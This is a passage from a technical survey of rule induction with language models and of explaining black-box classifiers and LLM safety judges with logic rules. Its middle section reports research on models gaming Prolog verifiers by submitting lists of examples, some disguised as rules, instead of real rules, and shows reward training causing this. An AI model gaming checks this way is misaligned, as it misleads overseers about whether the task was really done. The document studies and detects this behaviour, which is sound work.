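A language model can also contribute to the search procedure instead of proposing the rule itself. *ReaComp* (2026) turns the reasoning of language models into search programs. On SLR-Bench, these programs first pick out the conditions relevant to the task. They then try combinations layer by layer, rejecting some by their form alone, and stop at the first layer that contains a perfect rule. The programs need to be selective because each call to Prolog takes 50 to 200 milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds each, testing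 a million rules would take 28 hours.

Language models that answered directly did well up to level 10 but much worse from level 11, and one method scored almost zero at levels 16 to 20. The search programs' scores fell far less. Wizwand's *inductive prolog rule synthesis* page, which collects benchmark results, lists 86.7% overall and 58.4% at levels 16 to 20 for a combination of methods whose names match those in ReaComp. That would put the combination slightly ahead of the best models on the developers' own leaderboard, though the two sources may score answers differently.

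### Rules from images and text

All these tests supply the facts in a clean form. When a system is given photographs of trains or written descriptions instead, it has to find the facts as well as the rule. Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on this problem by Xia and colleagues, *Abductive logical rule induction by bridging inductive logic programming and multimodal large language models*. Its method, ILP-CoT, combines an ILP system with a multimodal model, which can interpret images as well as text.

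Abduction means inferring which facts would explain an observation. Suppose a photograph leaves it unclear whether the red car of t4 is short or long. If t4 is labelled "westbound" and the other trains support the red-short rule, the car is probably long. Abduction could therefore correct some of the perception errors that World2Rules can only filter out, but it relies on the labels being right and the rule being roughly known. If the labels come from a black box that makes mistakes, abduction could change a correct fact to fit a wrong label.

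### What exhaustive search guarantees

Like Popper, ALBI reports a solution only after Prolog has confirmed that it covers every positive example and no negative one. This holds however the language model arrives at its candidates. Popper also guarantees that, given enough time, it will find a rule if one exists within its limits, and that the rule will be as small as possible, but ALBI guarantees neither.

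The difference matters most when no rule exists. Suppose the facts about the six trains leave out length, so no rule can separate t1 from t4. Popper would search all the programs within its limits, find none that fits, and stop. Someone trying to explain a black box would learn from this that the box uses information the predicates don't capture, that its answers are inconsistent, or that the rule is larger than the limits allow.

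ALBI might lock the rule "has a green car", which covers t3 and no negative example. It would then spend its remaining rounds looking for a rule for t1 and t2. No such rule can exist, because t2 now also looks the same as t6. After 20 rounds it would return a partial program, and the user couldn't tell whether the task was impossible or the model had missed the answer.

Popper's guarantee holds only if its search finishes. In Cropper and Morel's experiments, the number of possible rules reached about 10¹⁶, and a search of that size may run out of time even with good pruning. If the search stops before finding a rule, one may still exist. One could try a language model first and use Popper if that fails, with limits tight enough for the search to finish.

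Neither method can guarantee that the rule it finds is the one that produced the labels. All six trains have at most two cars, so the rule "one car is both red and short, and the train has at most two cars" fits them just as well as the true rule. Only a new example, such as a three-car train with a short red car, can distinguish the two rules.

*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) describes a method that asks for such examples, though it learns Python programs rather than Prolog rules. A language model supplies candidate programs and their initial probabilities. The method then queries an oracle, a source that gives the correct output for any input. The paper proves guarantees about the number of queries needed and the accuracy of the resulting program. On the CodeARC benchmark, the method was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than an agent that relied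 on the language model alone, and it used up to 10.5 fewer examples. The guarantees depend on making new queries, which a fixed set of past decisions does not allow.

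## Rules that fit the examples without explaining them

Prolog checks whether a hypothesis is complete and consistent by testing only whether it labels the given examples correctly, regardless of how it does so. A list of the positive examples therefore passes this extensional check, and some language models submit such lists when the rule is hard to find.

### A list that passes

The three facts `eastbound(t1)`, `eastbound(t2)` and `eastbound(t3)` fit the six trains, but with only these facts loaded, Prolog returns false for any seventh train, even one with a red short car. Together, the facts still score 3 points under Aleph's default formula and 200 under ALBI's, the same as the true rule.

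ALBI breaks ties in favour of the program with the fewest clauses, so the true rule would win if the model proposed both. But a list can also take the form of a single rule. In Prolog, a semicolon means "or":

```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, c1) ; has_car(T, c2) ; has_car(T, c4).
```

Each car belongs to only one train, so naming the car identifies the train. At a glance this looks like a real rule, with a variable and conditions, and it has just one clause.

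### Renaming the trains

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, describe a test that catches both kinds of list:

1. The model receives a task and writes one hypothesis.
2. Prolog runs the hypothesis on the original facts and compares the results with the labels.
3. A program gives every train and car a new name throughout the facts and labels. Attributes such as `red` and `short` stay the same.
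4. Prolog runs the same hypothesis, unchanged, on the renamed task.
5. If the hypothesis passes step 2 but fails step 4, it counts as a shortcut.

For the six trains, t1 might become u1 and its car c1 might become d1:

```
has_car(u1, d1).   colour(d1, red).   len(d1, short).
```

The correct label is now `eastbound(u1)`. The red-short rule matches car d1 and derives this label. The plain list still derives `eastbound(t1)`, but no train has that name any more, so it misses all three positive examples. The disguised list fails too, because no train has a car called c1.

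The test needs only the model's answer, so it works on closed models. Anyone can test their own rule with AIML-TUDA's *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, an online tool that runs both checks.

The test detects whether a rule depends on the names of individual objects, but it can't detect a rule that lists the trains by description. For example, a rule might say that a train is eastbound if it has a red short car and no other car, or a red short car and a blue long one, or a red short car and a green long one. This rule fits all six trains under any names, but it wrongly excludes a train with a red short car and a yellow long one.

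The test can also reject a correct clause. If a bank's black box turns down everyone on a blacklist, a clause that names a blacklisted customer describes the box accurately but fails the test after renaming. Whoever applies the test must first decide which names are arbitrary.

### Which models write lists

Helff and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 tasks from SLR-Bench, with one answer per task. The benchmark's prompt, which they specified in their earlier paper, asks for a rule of the form `eastbound(Train) :- Body`, so a plain list also breaks the instructions. GPT-5-mini still answered one task with ten facts, from `eastbound(train0)` to `eastbound(train9)`, and GPT-5 answered another with a disguised list of cars.

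The table gives the number of lists per model. It also compares the models' percentage scores on the hardest 250 tasks with the approximate scores they would have had if lists counted as correct.

| Model | Lists in 1,000 tasks | Levels 16–20, real rules only | Levels 16–20, lists included |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Olmo-3 32B | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2 | 5 |
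| GPT-5 | 4 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 32 | 23 | 30 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 84 | 44 | 68 |
| GPT-5-nano | 368 | 3 | 77 |

If only the extensional check had been used for scoring, GPT-5-nano would have come first on the hardest tasks, although it found a real rule for only 3% of them. No model from the GPT-4 or Ministral families wrote any lists. Across all models, Helff and colleagues counted 40 lists at levels 1 to 10 and 458 at levels 11 to 20, so models write lists mostly when the rule is hard to find. But GPT-5-nano, a small model, wrote almost three quarters of the lists, so these totals mainly reflect its behaviour.

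Helff and colleagues attribute the lists to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when a program confirms its answer. They had to presume which of OpenAI's models received this training. Among the open models, Olmo-3 32B received it and wrote no lists, while Olmo-3.1, which received more of it, wrote 13.

The group's newer leaderboard makes the pattern less clear. Of its 56 entries, 30 have no lists, including reasoning models such as Gemini-3-flash-preview and GPT-5.4 Mini, so training of this kind evidently doesn't lead every model to write lists. OpenAI models have the seven highest counts, including 140 for o3 Mini. More reasoning effort doesn't always produce more lists. AIML-TUDA reports 4, 57 and 11 for GPT-OSS 120B at low, medium and high effort.

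Helff and colleagues also suggest that the disguised lists show pressure to conceal the shortcut. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the prompt requires a rule with a body, and a model that had only a list would have to write the list in that form to comply.

### Changing only the check

To find out whether training can cause the behaviour, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model on SLR-Bench tasks for about 500 steps. They rewarded one copy for passing the extensional check and the other for passing the check after renaming, and kept everything else the same. They tracked both scores for both copies, on a scale up to 10.

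In the first copy, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the extensional score kept climbing while the other levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. In the second copy, the gap stayed close to zero throughout.

This is the best evidence in the paper, because only the check differed. It shows that an extensional reward can teach a model to write lists, and that renaming the objects removes the incentive. GPT-5-nano may have learned the habit in a different way, since OpenAI may have trained it on quite different tasks. The experiment also used a small model, and all the training and test tasks were about trains. Helff and colleagues leave open whether the results apply to other kinds of reasoning.

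### Renaming the predicates

Benterki and colleagues used renaming to answer another question: does a language model find rules by examining the examples, or by guessing from the predicates' names? A name like `parent` suggests a rule about families before the model has looked at any data. They therefore replaced every predicate with a code. The facts about t1 would become:

```
p1(t1, c1).   p2(c1, red).   p3(c1, short).
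```

In ALBI, the model has to solve the renamed task from the beginning, whereas Helff and colleagues rerun an existing answer. All three models still solved all 30 tasks but needed more rounds. The average number of rounds rose from 1.4 to 1.9 for GPT 5.4 Pro, from 1.7 to 2.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 1.5 to 2.5 for Claude Opus 4.6. The share of tasks that took more than one round rose from 40% to 57%.

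So meaningful names helped the models but weren't necessary. Benterki and colleagues call this evidence of "genuine structural induction". But ALBI counts a task as solved when the program passes the extensional check, so a model that just listed the examples for every task would also have scored 100% before and after renaming. The programs were also sometimes longer after renaming. In one Zendo task, the solution grew from two rules to seven, which might mean that the model was covering the examples case by case.

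A model may also recognise a familiar problem from its structure, as one did with the poker hands even when they were described with neutral names. The same could have happened with some of ALBI's public tasks.

| | Renaming objects | Renaming predicates |
|---|---|---|
| What happens next | The same rule runs on the renamed facts | The model solves the renamed task afresh |
| Detects | Rules that depend on particular trains or cars | Models that need meaningful names to find a rule |
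| Misses | Lists of descriptions, and rules that fit by coincidence | Lists of any kind, and problems recognised by their structure |

### Case lists without names

Evidence from outside the train tasks suggests the broader problem is common, even where plain lists are impossible. In *INDUCTION*, Batzoglou (2026) gave models several small "worlds" of 5 to 12 objects, with two properties (P and Q) and two relations (R and S). Some objects in each world were labelled positive, and the model had to write one first-order formula that picked out exactly those objects in every world.

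The formula language has no names for objects, so a model can't list them, and every formula automatically passes the object-renaming test. Models still found ways to treat the worlds case by case. In one task, the hidden rule was that everything x is related to by S is itself related by R to something with property Q. The length of a formula is measured by the number of nodes when its symbols are arranged as a tree, and this one has 15. GPT-5.2 returned a formula with 370 nodes that checks for features that distinguish the worlds, then applies different conditions in each case. This formula labelled every object correctly.

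To test whether such formulas also fit new examples, Batzoglou generated five new worlds per task and labelled them with the hidden rule. GPT-5.4's formulas matched 92.6% of the new worlds when they were at most one node longer than the hidden rule, and 24.8% when they were longer than that. Harder tasks might produce both longer formulas and more errors, so Batzoglou also compared different models' answers to the same task. In that comparison, the compact formulas matched 86.9% of new worlds and the longer ones 12.5%.

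Newer models still fit the examples far more often than they generalise. *Hypothesis Frontier* (Batzoglou, 2026) combined language models with a program that repairs and simplifies their formulas. On 64 hard tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol fitted all the given labels 89.1% of the time, but only 32.8% of its answers also held in every new world.

A related problem appears in rules written in English. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to solve coloured-grid puzzles and state the rule they had used. People then judged whether each rule captured the idea behind the puzzle. About 27% of OpenAI o3's correct solutions came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for human participants. However, about 19% of the human rules for correct solutions could not be classified.

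In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 took the least common colours, sorted them by their code numbers and chose the one with the second-smallest number. This gave the right answer, but the code numbers were arbitrary. Renaming objects while keeping their attributes fixed wouldn't expose such a rule, because here the attributes have arbitrary names.

### When shortening breaks a rule

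Shortening long formulas did little to help them generalise in Batzoglou's tests. The simplifier runs after the search has ended and accepts a change only if the formula still labels every given object the same way. On the 64 hard tasks, it shortened 45.6% of the formulas that fitted, and the average length fell from 128.3 to 98.4 nodes. The share of answers that held in every new world rose only from 18.9% to 20.0%.

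Every formula no longer than the hidden rule held in all the new worlds, while at most 1.7% of those that exceeded its length by more than 25 nodes did. When two formulas were both longer than the hidden rule, the shorter one had no clear advantage. Outside a benchmark, nobody knows how long the true rule is, so it is hard to tell whether a formula is short enough.

Shortening rules can also make them worse. One of ALBI's tasks is Andersen's points-to analysis, which works out which variables in a program may hold the address of which others. The textbook solution has four rules, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found all four in one round. But the task has no negative examples, so every hypothesis is consistent, even a clause stating that everything points to everything.

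On this task, GPT 5.4 Pro damaged a correct rule in ALBI's simplification step, and Prolog accepted the change because the program still covered every positive example. Popper's program for the same task, produced without any simplification step, relied on coincidences in the background facts and, according to Benterki and colleagues, would fail on larger programs.

The trains show how this happens. Suppose the data contain only t1, t2 and t3. A simplifier can drop the length condition from the red-short rule, then drop the colour condition, and end with:

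```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C).
```

This rule classifies every train with a car as eastbound, and it passes the check. Putting t4 back in the data would stop a simplifier from dropping the length condition first, because t4 has a long red car. Train t5 has a short blue car, so it would stop a simplifier from dropping the colour condition and keeping the length condition.

### New examples and limits on names

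A list rejects every train it doesn't name. This is correct for new westbound trains, so only a new eastbound train can show that the list fails, and any one is enough. An over-shortened rule accepts too many trains, which only a new westbound train can show.

Held-out cases, which the learner never sees, should therefore include both eastbound and westbound trains, scored separately, because a list scores well overall when most of the new trains are westbound. They also need to break the coincidences in the original data, such as a link between a car's length and its number of wheels. Batzoglou's new worlds come from the same generator as the old ones, so they don't test whether a rule relies on such coincidences.

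Carefully chosen negative examples, such as the near-identical trains in the easiest SLR-Bench tasks, can target a particular shortcut. The benchmark's generator can build them because it has access to the rule. Someone studying a black box doesn't know the rule, but could change one attribute of an example at a time and run the box again.

In another version of the INDUCTION tasks, Batzoglou's task generator looks for simple wrong formulas that still fit the examples, then adds two or three worlds labelled according to one of them. An answer fails if it reproduces those labels exactly. The best models almost never failed this way. For GPT-5.2, only 0.5% of answers did, and 82.5% met all the conditions. Yet even the short formulas among the accepted answers matched only 7 to 17% of new worlds labelled by the hidden rule, depending on the model. The added worlds excluded the wrong formulas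 that the generator looked for but left many others.

The third remedy is to forbid the names of individual trains and cars in a hypothesis, while allowing values such as `red`. Popper's rules contain only variables, so Popper can't write a list of names. When a language model writes the rules, code has to enforce the limit, because models don't always follow the prompt.

Even then, a rule can use an attribute to identify a single example. If the facts include each train's exact weight, a condition such as `weight(T, 41270)` may single out one train as reliably as `t1` does. A clause like this contains no forbidden name, and it passes the renaming test because renaming the trains doesn't change their attributes. Loan records contain many such details, including exact incomes and application dates, so a learner would need to round them or group them into ranges first.

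## Fitting rules to the answers of a black-box model

A rule that explains a black box should reproduce its mistakes as well as its correct answers. For example, a bank that wants to know why its model rejects good customers needs a rule that rejects the same customers. If the black box is a language model, asking it what rule it uses seems to be a shortcut.

### The rule a model states and the rule it follows

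Suppose a language model sorts the six trains as the earlier black box did, calling a train eastbound whenever it has a red car. When someone asks for its rule in Prolog, it writes:

```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), colour(C, red), len(C, short).
```

This is the true rule for the trains, but it isn't the rule the model followed. Running it gives a fidelity of only 4/6, because the model also classified t4 and t6 as eastbound. The error is visible in t1 and t4, which each have one red car and differ only in its length. The stated rule gives these two trains different answers, but the model gave them the same one.

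A failed test proves that the model doesn't follow its stated rule, but a passed test doesn't prove that it does. The stated rule would have agreed with the model every time if the test had covered only t1, t2, t3 and t5. The test also needs a rule that a computer can run, which is a good reason to ask for clauses instead of a paragraph of English.

Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, warn that language models' explanations of their own decisions often sound persuasive but aren't causally connected to the real reasons. They cite four papers from 2024, which are too old to show how often the models of late 2026 misdescribe their reasons. Beger and colleagues' 2025 grid-puzzle results don't show this either, because people checked the models' stated rules against the puzzles, not against the models' answers on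 further cases.

Arithmetic shows how far apart the two rules could be. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) builds on evidence that language models calculate with many small heuristics, such as neurons that respond to numbers ending in 0, rather than one general procedure. If such a model said that it carries digits as taught at school, its rule would always give the right result. But Qwen2-7B, one of the models in the study, answered only 71.8% of the arithmetic prompts correctly. A rule that is always right would therefore have a fidelity of 71.8%, because it would disagree with the model wherever the model was wrong.

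### From answers to a rule

If the model's own statement fails, or the black box can't make one, someone has to work the rule out from its answers:

1. Choose the inputs. The rule will describe the box only for inputs like these.
2. Put them to the box and record its answers. A language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, so it helps to turn off random sampling.
3. Describe each input with predicates.
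4. Induce a rule, with the box's answers in place of the true labels.
5. Measure fidelity on new inputs that played no part in steps 3 and 4.

The fourth step changes the target from the true labels to the box's answers. In *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), this made little difference, even on the box's mistakes, where one would expect the change to show up. *J-Miner* tested small language models trained to classify texts, for example as spam or not spam. Across six tasks with two possible answers, the classifiers got about 281 test texts wrong, and the rules repeated 186 of these mistakes (66.2%). The researchers then kept the same variables but refitted the rules to the true labels. The refitted rules still repeated 179 of the mistakes (63.7%), and overall fidelity fell only from 88.8% to 88.7%.

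So changing the target made a difference of seven mistakes. The two sets of labels were nearly the same, because the classifiers were right 85.5% to 98% of the time, depending on the task. The classifier's answers had also already guided the choice of variables. Still, the comparison is a reason to report fidelity on the black box's mistakes separately, because a rule can reach high overall fidelity to an accurate black box mostly by predicting the correct labels.

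### What a constant answer scores

The empty rule did well on the trains because the black box labelled five of the six eastbound. The same can happen when the black box is a language model acting as a judge. If it labels 90 of 100 prompts harmless, a program that labels every prompt harmless has a fidelity of 90%.

A rule with a fidelity of 92% does only slightly better than the constant answer, with a skill of 1 − 8/10 = 0.2 by Burger's formula. If the judge had called half the prompts harmful, the same fidelity would give a skill of 1 − 8/50 = 0.84. A fidelity score is hard to interpret without the constant answer's score, which published results often leave out.

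### Programs built from word scores

One way to choose the predicates is to find which features mattered for each answer. *Induction of Non-Monotonic Logic Programs to Explain Boosted Tree Models Using LIME* (Shakerin and Gupta, 2018) does this for boosted trees, which are classifiers made of many small decision trees. It uses LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input to find its most important features. For a heart patient with 13 recorded features, LIME might keep three. An ILP learner then searches for rules using only the features that LIME kept.

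Their learner writes a general rule first and then looks for exceptions. From a few examples of animals that can and can't fly, it produces:

```
fly(X) :- bird(X), \+ ab0(X).
ab0(X) :- penguin(X).
```

The invented predicate `ab0` collects the abnormal cases. This form could suit a black box that usually follows a simple policy but departs from it for certain groups, because a reader can see the exceptions in one place.

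Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *From large language models to small logic programs*, applied the idea to text. They trained versions of BERT, an early language model, to classify messages, and explained them with a method called GELPE. GELPE first uses an explainer such as LIME to score each word in a message by its effect on BERT's answer. It then averages each word's scores over many messages and keeps the K highest-scoring words for each class, plus pairs of these words that occur close together. Each message becomes a row of yes-or-no values for whether it contains each word or pair. A standard algorithm grows a decision tree that predicts BERT's answers from these rows, and each path through the tree becomes a rule.

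No language model writes anything here. BERT is only the object of study.

| Messages | Explainer | K | Rules | Conditions per rule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube comments | LIME | 50 | 32 | 6.7 | 88.0% |
| YouTube comments | LIME | 150 | 57 | 9.4 | 94.0% |
| Election tweets | SHAP | 250 | 16 | 4.1 | 70.5% |
| Election tweets | gradient | 250 | 369 | 17.9 | 76.8% |

SHAP divides the credit for an answer among the parts of the input, and the gradient method measures how sensitive the answer is to each part. The program for classifying YouTube comments as spam or legitimate used plausible signs of spam, including the misspelling "suscribe". The election tweets, which BERT sorted by moral theme, were much harder. Increasing the number of rules from 16 to 369 raised fidelity by six points, but few people would read 369 rules with 18 conditions each.

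Even the shorter programs are harder to read than they look, because each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed. The last rule for the YouTube comments just labels a comment as spam. Written as an independent Prolog clause, it would need conditions to exclude everything the 31 earlier rules cover.

Agiollo and colleagues also tested GELPE on a public collection of text messages, again to separate spam from legitimate messages, and got fidelities between 86.2% and 91.8%. They didn't report the fidelity of a program that always gives the same answer. About 87% of the messages are legitimate, so a program that always answers "legitimate" would agree with an accurate classifier about 87% of the time. With K = 50, none of the seven explainers they tried led to a program with fidelity above 87.4%.

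The choice of explainer strongly affected the results. Agiollo and colleagues found that most of the seven explainers barely agreed on which words were important, even for the same model and the same messages. LIME and SHAP, the two best known, showed no correlation. On the YouTube comments with K = 50, LIME led to a program with 88% fidelity and SHAP to one with 43.2%. A program that always gave the model's more common answer would score at least 50%, since there are only two possible answers.

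### Concepts in place of words

A rule about words can't easily express that a prompt mentions violence in a harmless context. Gajcin and colleagues therefore use a language model to name concepts. They study language models that judge whether prompts are harmful. One judge in their examples wrongly labels this prompt as harmful: "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?"

The judge outputs only a label, so a separate language model suggests reasons for each possible verdict and condenses them into short concepts. LIME finds the words that most affected the judge's verdict, here "cut off" towards harmful and "fish" and "cooking" towards harmless. A language model then checks whether these words support each concept, and the method drops the concepts they don't support. The final explanation is that the judge labelled the prompt harmful *because* of "cutting off heads" and "distressing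 imagery", *despite* the "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry".

This check is useful but limited. LIME changes the words of the prompt and reruns the judge, which gives some evidence that the words matter. But nobody reruns the judge with a concept removed, so the claim that "distressing imagery" played any part depends on another language model's output.

The second stage, GloVE, merges the explanations of many prompts. It groups similar concepts and has a language model propose common labels for each group. A separate program then chooses the label that follows from the most concepts in the group. Finally, GloVE extracts rules of the form "harmful if A, despite B or C".

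The word "despite" is misleading in these rules. As Gajcin and colleagues define them, such a rule applies only if the prompt contains A and at least one of the opposing concepts. In Prolog, a rule might become:

```
harmful(P) :- concept(P, violence),
              ( concept(P, cooking) ; concept(P, fiction) ).
```

Read literally, this rule labels a violent request harmful if it's about cooking or fiction, but doesn't cover a violent request that's about neither. GloVE writes an unconditional rule only for concepts for which it never found an opposing concept, so it wouldn't write one for `violence`. Another concept in the prompt would have to trigger the right verdict for such a request.

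Gajcin and colleagues compared GloVE with GELPE on seven collections of prompts and two judges. The fidelities in per cent were:

| Prompts | Granite Guardian: GloVE | GELPE | Llama Guard: GloVE | GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88 | 61 | 93 | 97 |
| BeaverTails | 71 | 71 | 73 | 73 |
| HarmBench | 98 | 34 | 97 | 99 |
| OpenAIMod | 83 | 71 | 57 | 68 |
| SafeRLHF | 84 | 56 | 70 | 61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95 | 22 | 97 | 99 |
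| XSTest | 74 | 52 | 60 | 63 |

For Granite Guardian, GloVE was ahead on six collections, often by a wide margin, and level on BeaverTails. For Llama Guard, it was ahead only on SafeRLHF, level on BeaverTails, and behind on the other five, usually by a few points. Small gaps mean little here, because GloVE's fidelity for Granite Guardian on OpenAIMod dropped from 83% to 74% in a second run, which was done to test GloVE's components.

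The table has no column for a program that always gives the same answer. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests consist of harmful requests, so a program that always answers "harmful" would match a competent judge on them almost every time. GloVE's largest leads over GELPE, 64 and 73 points, are on these two benchmarks and mostly reflect how badly GELPE did.

The results for Llama Guard on XSTest have the opposite problem. GELPE agreed with the judge on 63% of prompts, but its F1 score was 0.08, so it almost never identified a prompt that the judge had labelled harmful. These two figures imply that always answering "harmless" would have scored about 61%. GloVE scored 60%, with a much better F1 of 0.66. It flagged the prompts that the judge had labelled harmful, but also many others.

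Gajcin and colleagues also tested what happens when the prompts change. In one version, they surrounded each prompt with unrelated text. Granite Guardian's accuracy on OpenAIMod fell by 29 points, while the accuracy of the GloVE rules rose by 4. They present the rules' greater robustness as a strength, but it is a weakness in an explanation of the judge, because faithful rules would have reproduced the judge's serious flaw and failed on the same prompts.

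Gajcin and colleagues then tested whether the rules help people predict the judge's verdicts. Eighteen employees of their company each saw 10 prompts from XSTest and guessed the verdicts. One group had GloVE's explanation and the other had GELPE's. The GloVE group was right 60% of the time and the GELPE group 58%, which is not a significant difference. If the groups were equal in size, they differed by about two guesses out of 90. Participants did rate GloVE's explanation as more useful (p = 0.04), but the researchers acknowledge that people struggled to understand the explanations. The study had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether either explanation helped.

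### Planting a rule to see if a method finds it

Nobody knows the true rule behind Granite Guardian's verdicts, so explanations of them can only be scored on fidelity. A researcher who plants a rule in a model can also check whether a method finds it. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (Sovrano, 2025) does this with five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

Each model first rated thousands of topics from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, such as how common, positive or controversial they are. It then explained each topic, and other programs measured features of the explanations, such as their length and how subjective they were. A wrapper program secretly added an instruction whenever a topic's ratings met a certain condition. For example, it asked for several paragraphs if a topic was uncommon and at least moderately positive:

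```
long_explanation(T) :-
    common(T, C),   C =< 2,
    positive(T, P), P >= 3.
```

With 14 combinations of a planted condition and a measured effect, and five models, each method had 70 chances to rank the exact condition first. Ordinary decision trees never succeeded. RuleFit, an established method that turns boosted trees into rules and selects a few of them by regression, succeeded 22 times. Sovrano's own method, RuleSHAP, succeeded 40 times. It adds SHAP scores to RuleFit so that both steps favour the features that matter most overall.

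Sovrano also measured how well each method's top rule picked out the topics that had triggered the instruction, whether or not its wording matched the planted rule. This fidelity score is a correlation, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. The median was 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit, even though RuleSHAP found the exact rule nearly twice as often. An auditor who had only the fidelity scores would have had no reason to prefer either method.

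In some ways this was an easy test. The wrapper used the same ratings that the methods received, so the true rule could always be expressed in the available predicates. Someone studying a real black box can't be sure of this. The planted conditions were also simple, but RuleSHAP did much worse on those that applied to ratings of 1, 3 and 5 but not 2 and 4. It also returned between 943 and 2,316 rules per model, so a user has to rely on the ranking.

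A planted rule of this kind also doesn't show how a language model makes its own decisions, because the condition was in the wrapper and the model only followed the instruction it received.

### Reading the model's internals

Two methods from 2026 examine the model's internals as well as its answers, so they can't be used on closed models, but they can test a rule in more ways.

Gao and colleagues look at hidden states, the lists of numbers that a language model computes at each position in a text. Their method, J-Miner, translates these into words from the model's vocabulary. A variable such as `bad` is true if "bad" is among the strongest words at any position in the text. J-Miner ranks the variables by how much their values differ between the classifier's two answers, keeps the top few, and uses them to fit a rule to the classifier's answers.

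Unlike the evaluations of GELPE and GloVE, this one reports what a constant answer would score. The average fidelities on new texts, over the six tasks with two possible answers, were:

| Rule | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Classifier's most common answer, always | 50–57%, depending on the task |
| 16 words that occur in the text, with weights | 71.7% |
| One internal variable | 76.7% |
| Up to five internal variables, joined by "and", "or" and "not" | 86.0% |
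| 16 internal variables, with weights | 88.8% |

A scorecard that adds up weights gave the best result, but it is closer to a regression than to a logic program. The five-variable rules are proper logical rules and lost less than three points.

The variable names can mislead a reader, because a clause with the condition `amazing` describes a state of the network rather than the text. In the sentence "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variable `amazing` is true because the model's state at "soooo" translates to "amazing". When a variable was true, its word occurred in the text only 9.8% of the time.

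To test whether the variables matter, Gao and colleagues deleted the words where the rule's most influential variable had appeared. Their predictions of whether this would raise or lower the classifier's score were right 12 percentage points more often than for random deletions of the same length. In one case, deleting "dark" and "shameless" from a text that the classifier had labelled toxic changed the label. However, deleting a word can change several variables at once, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of one.

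MechaRule, a method by Sovrano and colleagues, intervenes directly on the network. It starts with arithmetic prompts and the model's answers. A language model compares correct and incorrect answers and proposes predicates, such as "the first number is divisible by 3" or "the result is between 175 and 200", and the researchers add a few of their own. RuleSHAP then builds rules for when the model succeeds.

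These rules guide a search for individual neurons that affect the answers. Here a neuron is one number in a layer's output, and switching it off means replacing it with its average value. MechaRule switches off groups of neurons, discards the groups with little effect, and splits the rest until single neurons remain. For each neuron MechaRule finds, RuleSHAP builds another rule that predicts when switching off that neuron will change the answer.

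In three models, the search found 485 such neurons for arithmetic. Every correct answer depended on at least one of them, and became wrong when that neuron was switched off. For 241 of the neurons, about half, the rule predicted the effect well on new problems (a correlation of at least 0.7). The others clearly affected the answers, but the available predicates couldn't describe when.

Sovrano and colleagues also tested how much the initial rules contributed. Good rules helped, but much of the result didn't depend on them. Across the arithmetic task and a second task, getting a model to comply with harmful requests, a total of 399 neurons ended up with a reliable rule of their own when the researchers used the proper rules. The total was 342 when they divided the examples by similarity instead, and 124 when they used fake rules learned from shuffled labels.

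### Which part the language model writes

In most of this work the language model is the thing under study, and other software writes the rules.

| Method | Model under study | Source of the predicates | What builds the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakerin and Gupta's | boosted trees | columns of a table, chosen by LIME | an ILP learner |
| GELPE | BERT | words, chosen by an explainer | a decision tree |
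| GloVE | language-model judges | concepts written by a language model | a procedure that merges checked explanations |
| RuleSHAP | chat models | 11 fixed properties, rated by the model under study | boosted trees and regression |
| J-Miner | small text classifiers | words read from hidden states | a search for short rules, or regression |
| MechaRule | small open models | a language model and the researchers | boosted trees |

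A language model writes predicates or concepts in GloVE and MechaRule, but it doesn't write the finished rule in any of the six. The ALBI loop, in which a language model proposes clauses and Prolog tests them, could produce finished rules if it were given a black box's answers as labels. It would need a different scoring formula, because the current one ranks any rule that covers a negative example below a rule that covers nothing. A readable rule for a real black box will almost always give a different answer from the black box on some inputs.

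### From high fidelity to "this is how the model decides"

The case for saying that a rule explains a model's decisions is strongest when the rule has passed a demanding test. Suppose a rule agrees with a loan model on thousands of new applications, including those the model gets wrong, and also predicts what happens when only an applicant's income or postcode is changed. A rejected applicant can use this rule to find out what would have led to approval, and a regulator can use it to check whether postcodes matter. If the rule held for every possible application, no answer from the model could contradict it, and it would seem pedantic to deny that the rule explains the decisions.

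The argument against relying on fidelity is that very different explanations can have the same fidelity, and there is now good evidence that this happens in practice. RuleFit and RuleSHAP matched the planted behaviour almost equally well, though one found the true condition far less often. Gao and colleagues repeated their procedure with two other ways of reading the hidden states, and fidelity stayed between 89.9% and 91.7%. In one of these versions, 40 of the 64 variables were word fragments or words in non-English scripts. Each version gives a different list of reasons for the same decisions, and we can't use fidelity to decide which list to believe.

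In another experiment, they kept J-Miner's rules fixed but trained a small separate model to predict the variables from the text, so that the rules could run without the original classifier. One version of this model also learned from the classifier's verdicts. Fidelity rose from 88.8% to 93.3%, but the predictions matched all 16 of the classifier's actual internal variables for only 17% of texts. Wrong predictions mostly moved the rule's output towards the classifier's verdict, so the rules matched the classifier more often but frequently gave reasons that were not the classifier's own.

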